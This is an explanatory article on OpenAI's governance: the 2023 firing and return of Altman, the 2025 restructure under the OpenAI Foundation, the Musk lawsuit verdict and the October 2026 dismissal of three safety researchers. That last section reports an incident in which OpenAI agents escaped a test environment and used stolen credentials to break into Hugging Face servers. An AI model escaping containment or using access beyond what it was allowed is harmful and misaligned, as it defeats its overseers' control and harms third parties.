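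Outsiders cannot check how the lawyers reached these conclusions, because OpenAI never released a written report. Altman later recalled that the new directors had received oral briefings, but someone involved disputed his account. Sutskever said he had no reason to doubt the independence of Taylor and Summers, but that he had been too removed from the investigation to judge its integrity. The review's finding on whether safety policy caused the firing matches the account of Toner, who had no interest in protecting Altman, so it is easier to believe than it would be on OpenAI's word alone.

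### Why Sutskever changed his mind

Fortune (2023) reported that Sutskever was the director who told Altman he was fired. Sutskever had not expected OpenAI's employees to "feel strongly either way", which was a serious misjudgement. By Monday he had publicly expressed regret for his part in the board's actions.

Sutskever testified at the trial that he supported Altman's return because "had I not done this, the company would be destroyed", the business news site CTech reported. His reversal was not an admission that the accusations were false. In the deposition, he described a meeting after the firing at which executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. As he remembered it, Toner replied that the destruction would be consistent with the mission. Sutskever said he could imagine agreeing with her in extreme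 circumstances, but at that point his answer was "definitely" no.

Sutskever was also "very unhappy" about one of the alternatives, a merger in which Anthropic would take over the leadership of OpenAI. The directors discussed it with Anthropic's leaders over the weekend. Early reports had said that Dario Amodei declined to discuss such a deal. Sutskever instead remembered a call on which Amodei and his sister Daniela, another Anthropic co-founder, were excited about the idea but raised practical obstacles. The other directors were much more open to it, and he recalled Toner as the most supportive.

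OpenAI's lawyer linked the merger talks to Toner's past work for Open Philanthropy, whose former head, Holden Karnofsky, is married to Daniela Amodei. The lawyer's questions resembled the theory about Dustin Moskovitz that had spread from Hacker News in 2023. But Sutskever said that the merger was proposed on the weekend after the firing, and that he did not know which side had approached the other first. The talks are therefore poor evidence of why the board fired Altman.

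Money is another possible motive for the reversal. Sutskever's shares in OpenAI, which he valued at about $7 billion by May 2026, would have been worth far less if the company had collapsed. He testified that he was not worried about losing them at the time, but his lawyer would not let him say what they were worth in 2023. He also thought OpenAI was probably paying his legal fees, which might have given him a reason to testify favorably about the company, although his testimony about Altman was unfavorable.

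Sutskever left OpenAI on 14 May 2024, Metz (2024) reported in *Key player in on-again, off-again ouster of OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*. In his farewell post he wrote that he was confident the company would build AGI "that is both safe and beneficial" under Altman, Brockman and Murati. Pachocki succeeded him as chief scientist. Sutskever then co-founded a company called Safe Superintelligence, whose name encouraged people to think he had left over safety. When Musk's lawyer asked him under oath about his departure, he gave a different reason, "I had a big new vision," which was quoted in the headline of CTech's *Ilya Sutskever breaks silence on OpenAI departure*.

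## What did the episode show about nonprofit control and the accountability of AI labs?

OpenAI's directors had the legal power to fire Altman without the consent of investors or the wider staff, but they could not keep him out for even a week. The directors had no legal power to keep the people and computers the company depended on, and they did little to persuade anyone to stay.

### Why the dismissal did not last

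The employees could leave together, and Microsoft's job offers gave them somewhere to go. Murati texted Altman that the directors "don't care if everyone quits", Field reported. The directors seem to have cared more about where the employees went. Toner testified that Microsoft's offer "changed the calculus for us" about how best to pursue the nonprofit's mission, according to California Insider. If the staff had moved, the nonprofit would have controlled a company with few researchers, while its former employees built the same technology for an ordinary business.

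Nadella testified that he also wanted to stop Altman and Brockman from founding a new company or joining Google or Musk's xAI, Courthouse News reported. Murati asked Nadella to show public support so that OpenAI would not lose researchers to "Demis or Elon" (Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Musk). Altman asked Murati whether it was time to send the board the employees' letter, so he knew about it before it went out. The staff revolt was thus at least partly connected to his own negotiations.

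Microsoft also supplied the computing power that OpenAI needed to train and run its models. Nadella called the investment a "one-way door", according to GeekWire, because Microsoft could not build one supercomputer for itself and another for OpenAI. It had diverted scarce machines from its own AI teams. Microsoft therefore had a lot to lose if OpenAI fell apart, but its computing power also made the job offer credible, because researchers who moved there could expect to have the equipment to continue their work. Nadella did not need to threaten to cut OpenAI off for the directors to see the problem.

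Many employees also had money at stake. Investors led by Thrive Capital were preparing to buy shares from the staff at a valuation of about $80 billion, and the company was unlikely to be worth that much without its leaders. People may have signed the letter for the money, but they could also have thought the firing unfair, or found it awkward to refuse when nearly all their colleagues had signed.

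The directors did little to win them over. In a second statement, on Sunday, they wrote that Altman's behaviour and lack of transparency had undermined their ability to supervise the company, but again gave no example. Murati told Nadella she was not putting her name to it. Toner testified that Murati, who wanted the board to "legitimize" its decision, could have helped by telling her team how much her own complaints had contributed to that decision.

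Meanwhile, McCauley said in testimony reported by Piedmont Exedra that the directors heard Altman and Brockman were phoning employees and describing an "evil coup". Employees heard Altman's side that weekend but almost nothing from the directors. Microsoft's Nadella first wanted to know whether the board had found fraud, a security risk or something equally serious, and The American Bazaar reported that he never received a clear explanation either.

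### Did the structure fail, or the directors?

Critics of nonprofit control can point out that investors, a commercial partner and employees with shares reversed the board's decision in five days. McCauley had joined the board believing that OpenAI was "structured to resist pressure from investors". On this view, a nonprofit that relies on its subsidiary for money, staff and equipment can't credibly threaten to damage it, whatever its bylaws allow. If that is right, more skilful directors would have held out longer but still lost.

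However, this was a single, badly prepared attempt, and the legal structure held. Shareholders at an ordinary company could have voted the directors out, but Altman could return only with the directors' agreement. In exchange, they got an investigation and kept him off the new board for a time. Toner's testimony also suggests that they gave way partly because they thought a mass move to Microsoft would be worse for the mission. Even if the outcome was humiliating, the structure was supposed to make directors weigh that question.

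Those who think the structure was sound blame the way the directors used it. Nadella called the firing "amateur city". Schizer, Musk's expert witness, testified that a board may properly dismiss a chief executive who is not advancing the mission. The directors could have questioned the executives named in Sutskever's memo, agreed with Murati on what she would tell the staff, and prepared an explanation for Microsoft. They would then have had findings to present on Friday afternoon, when they offered only one sentence about candour.

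A longer inquiry would have been hard to hide from Altman, and Sutskever expected him to defeat it if he found out. McCauley said the structure needed the company's leaders to keep the board informed. The directors therefore depended on Altman and people who worked for him for the evidence they would need to remove him. Better preparation would not have changed that, and employees would still have had their shares and Microsoft an interest in hiring them. The board already depended on staff and Microsoft before the crisis, though its poor handling made defeat much more likely.

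### The case for regulation from outside

If those pressures exist at every lab, no board can restrain its company for long, because employees, customers and investors can move to a lab that has not slowed down. Unlike a promise by one company, a rule that bound every lab would leave them fewer places to go.

The Columbia law professor Dorothy Lund said, in comments carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), that companies run by people like Musk and Altman were developing a hugely important technology with no government-led initiative behind it. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher and new member of the nonprofit's board, went further in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026). He wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put that risk at 4 per cent over the next year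 and 15 per cent over three years, stressing that these were subjective estimates. He thought that reducing it enough would take domestic and international coordination.

But Christiano took the seat, which suggests he did not think boards were useless. He argued that developers can do a lot on their own, such as slowing down when necessary and sharing evidence about risks. Regulators, like the directors in 2023, learn much of what they know about a lab from the lab itself, and a national law does not bind a competitor abroad. Regulation may therefore not be enough, but the events of 2023 suggest that a board cannot manage without it when most of the staff and the main commercial partner oppose the board.

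### The new structure

Altman regained his board seat in March 2024. Fortune (2024) reported that three others joined at the same time: Sue Desmond-Hellmann, formerly of the Gates Foundation; Nicole Seligman, a former Sony lawyer; and Fidji Simo, who then ran the grocery delivery company Instacart. Later that year, OpenAI planned to end the nonprofit's oversight of the business.

State officials used charity law to stop that plan. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, began a review on 9 October 2024. Under Delaware law, she represents a nonprofit's intended beneficiaries, and OpenAI's are all of humanity (Delaware Department of Justice, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025). After she and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, pressed the company, it announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control. This is good evidence for outside oversight,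 but the two officials had this much influence because OpenAI was a charity. The internal structure that failed in 2023 therefore gave them the means to intervene.

The revised plan took effect on 28 October 2025. The capped-profit company became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received 26 per cent of the shares, then worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27 per cent, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47 per cent.

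The restructure removed the caps on returns, so the nonprofit lost its claim to everything above them. It now shares gains in proportion to its stake, like any other shareholder. It also holds a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued that a fair price would have left the nonprofit with over half the company, as reported in Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. He thought the nonprofit was selling its claim on the enormous profits AGI might bring for too little.

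Schizer made a related criticism at the Musk trial. He said that if the facts were as Musk's lawyers described them, the nonprofit had given up significant value in 2023 and 2025 without properly assessing what it got in return. A lawyer for Microsoft replied that the nonprofit's stake was now worth an estimated $200 billion and asked which part of its mission it could not afford. Schizer answered that it could have had more. The lawyer's question does not really address the criticism, because a charity can make a bad deal and still be very rich.

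So far the Foundation has spent little of this wealth. Taylor announced a $25 billion commitment to health and to protection against AI's risks but gave no timetable. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) put the Foundation's 2025 grants at about $41 million, although the new structure existed for only the last two months of that year.

The Foundation's control comes from a separate class of shares, Class N, which only it holds, and does not depend on its 26 per cent stake. The Delaware conditions and the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) set out what the Foundation can do with the Class N shares and what else OpenAI has promised.

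| Subject | What OpenAI agreed to | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the company's directors | The Foundation alone appoints them and can remove them | The Foundation's board may decide to give up its Class N shares |
| Stopping a release | The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a model even if it passes OpenAI's own risk thresholds | The Foundation can change the committee's authority after notifying California |
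| Changing the mission or selling control | The Foundation must approve, and must give California 21 days' notice | The memorandum gives the attorney general notice but no veto |
| Separating the two boards | Within a year, at least two Foundation directors must stay off the company's board | All the others may sit on both |
| Reporting | The company publishes yearly reports, and its senior staff meet the attorney general's office quarterly | California relied on information that OpenAI supplied |

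On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. That rule is stronger than most companies have, but its scope is uncertain. *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* (Bracy and Aguilar, 2026) notes that the company's articles do not define "safety and security decisions", and that the Foundation could sell all its ordinary shares and still choose the board.

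Bracy and Aguilar presented this as a danger to investors. OpenAI had filed preliminary papers for a stock market listing in June 2026, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI files paperwork opening the door to becoming a publicly traded company* (2026), and their coalition wanted regulators to make the company disclose such risks before it listed. The same feature is an advantage for anyone who wants the nonprofit to stay in charge, because the Foundation can sell shares to pay for charity without losing its votes.

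A more serious weakness is that the two boards are nearly the same. *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a critical review published a year after the agreement, counted 11 Foundation directors, nine of whom also sat on the company's board. The exceptions were Christiano and Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee. Christiano's appointment met the requirement for a second separate director about six weeks before the deadline. The review also listed conflicts of interest. Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo all held shares in the chip company Cerebras when OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with it.

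Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business (quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). Firing Altman was arguably an attempt to do that, but its failure mostly supports Weissman's view.

The new structure also leaves most of the pressures of 2023 in place. Employees can still walk out, and the returns on their shares are no longer capped. OpenAI depends less on Microsoft for computing power because Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to provide cloud services. But Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI also agreed to buy a further $250 billion of cloud services from Microsoft. If OpenAI were listed on the stock market, directors who dismissed a chief executive would also face a falling share price.

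### The verdict in Musk v. Altman

The spring 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit might have settled whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose. Musk accused Altman and Brockman of breaching a charitable trust, and his lawyers argued that the nonprofit had become a "shell" once employees and intellectual property moved to the business. OpenAI's lawyers replied that Musk had donated his $38 million without conditions, so there was no trust for him to enforce.

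On 18 May, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit* (2026) reported that they deliberated for less than two hours. They decided he had known of the conduct he complained about more than three years before he filed the case in 2024. The jury was advisory, so the final decision fell to Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who agreed and dismissed the claims, including one against Microsoft. Musk's lawyer said he would appeal.

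Musk had sought the removal of Altman and Brockman, the break-up of the for-profit company, and up to $150 billion for the nonprofit. OpenAI avoided all of this because he sued too late. The verdict is therefore not evidence that nonprofit control works or that it has failed. It leaves enforcement mainly to the attorneys general, and California's office has confirmed to Bracy and Aguilar's coalition that it is investigating OpenAI.

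### The dismissals of October 2026

On 9 October 2026, OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, includes both sides' accounts. The company said an investigation had found that the researchers broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that its work required "a high degree of trust". It denied that the firings were related to safety concerns or speaking out.

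The researchers give a different account. In July, a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in METR, an independent nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate. Korbak said he was told he was being fired for how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring. According to the researchers' letter, he had removed sensitive details before sharing material. He believed OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

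They addressed the letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. They warned that the company's internal and external statements about the dismissals were discouraging open disagreement about safety, and urged it to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors work inside the company.

Either account could be true. A lab has to protect some information, and a researcher with good intentions can still break a reasonable rule. But a company that wanted fewer awkward conversations with an outside evaluator could use the same rule as a pretext. OpenAI has not said publicly what the three disclosed or which policy they broke. The old board made much the same mistake with Altman when it said it had lost trust in him but gave no example.

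In 2023, more than 700 employees with another job waiting could bring a chief executive back within days. But the three safety researchers had no such leverage, and they appealed to oversight bodies whose leading members OpenAI's own nonprofit appoints. Christiano had written a month earlier that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". Applying that standard here would require someone independent of OpenAI's management to compare the researchers' messages with the policy and publish the findings.
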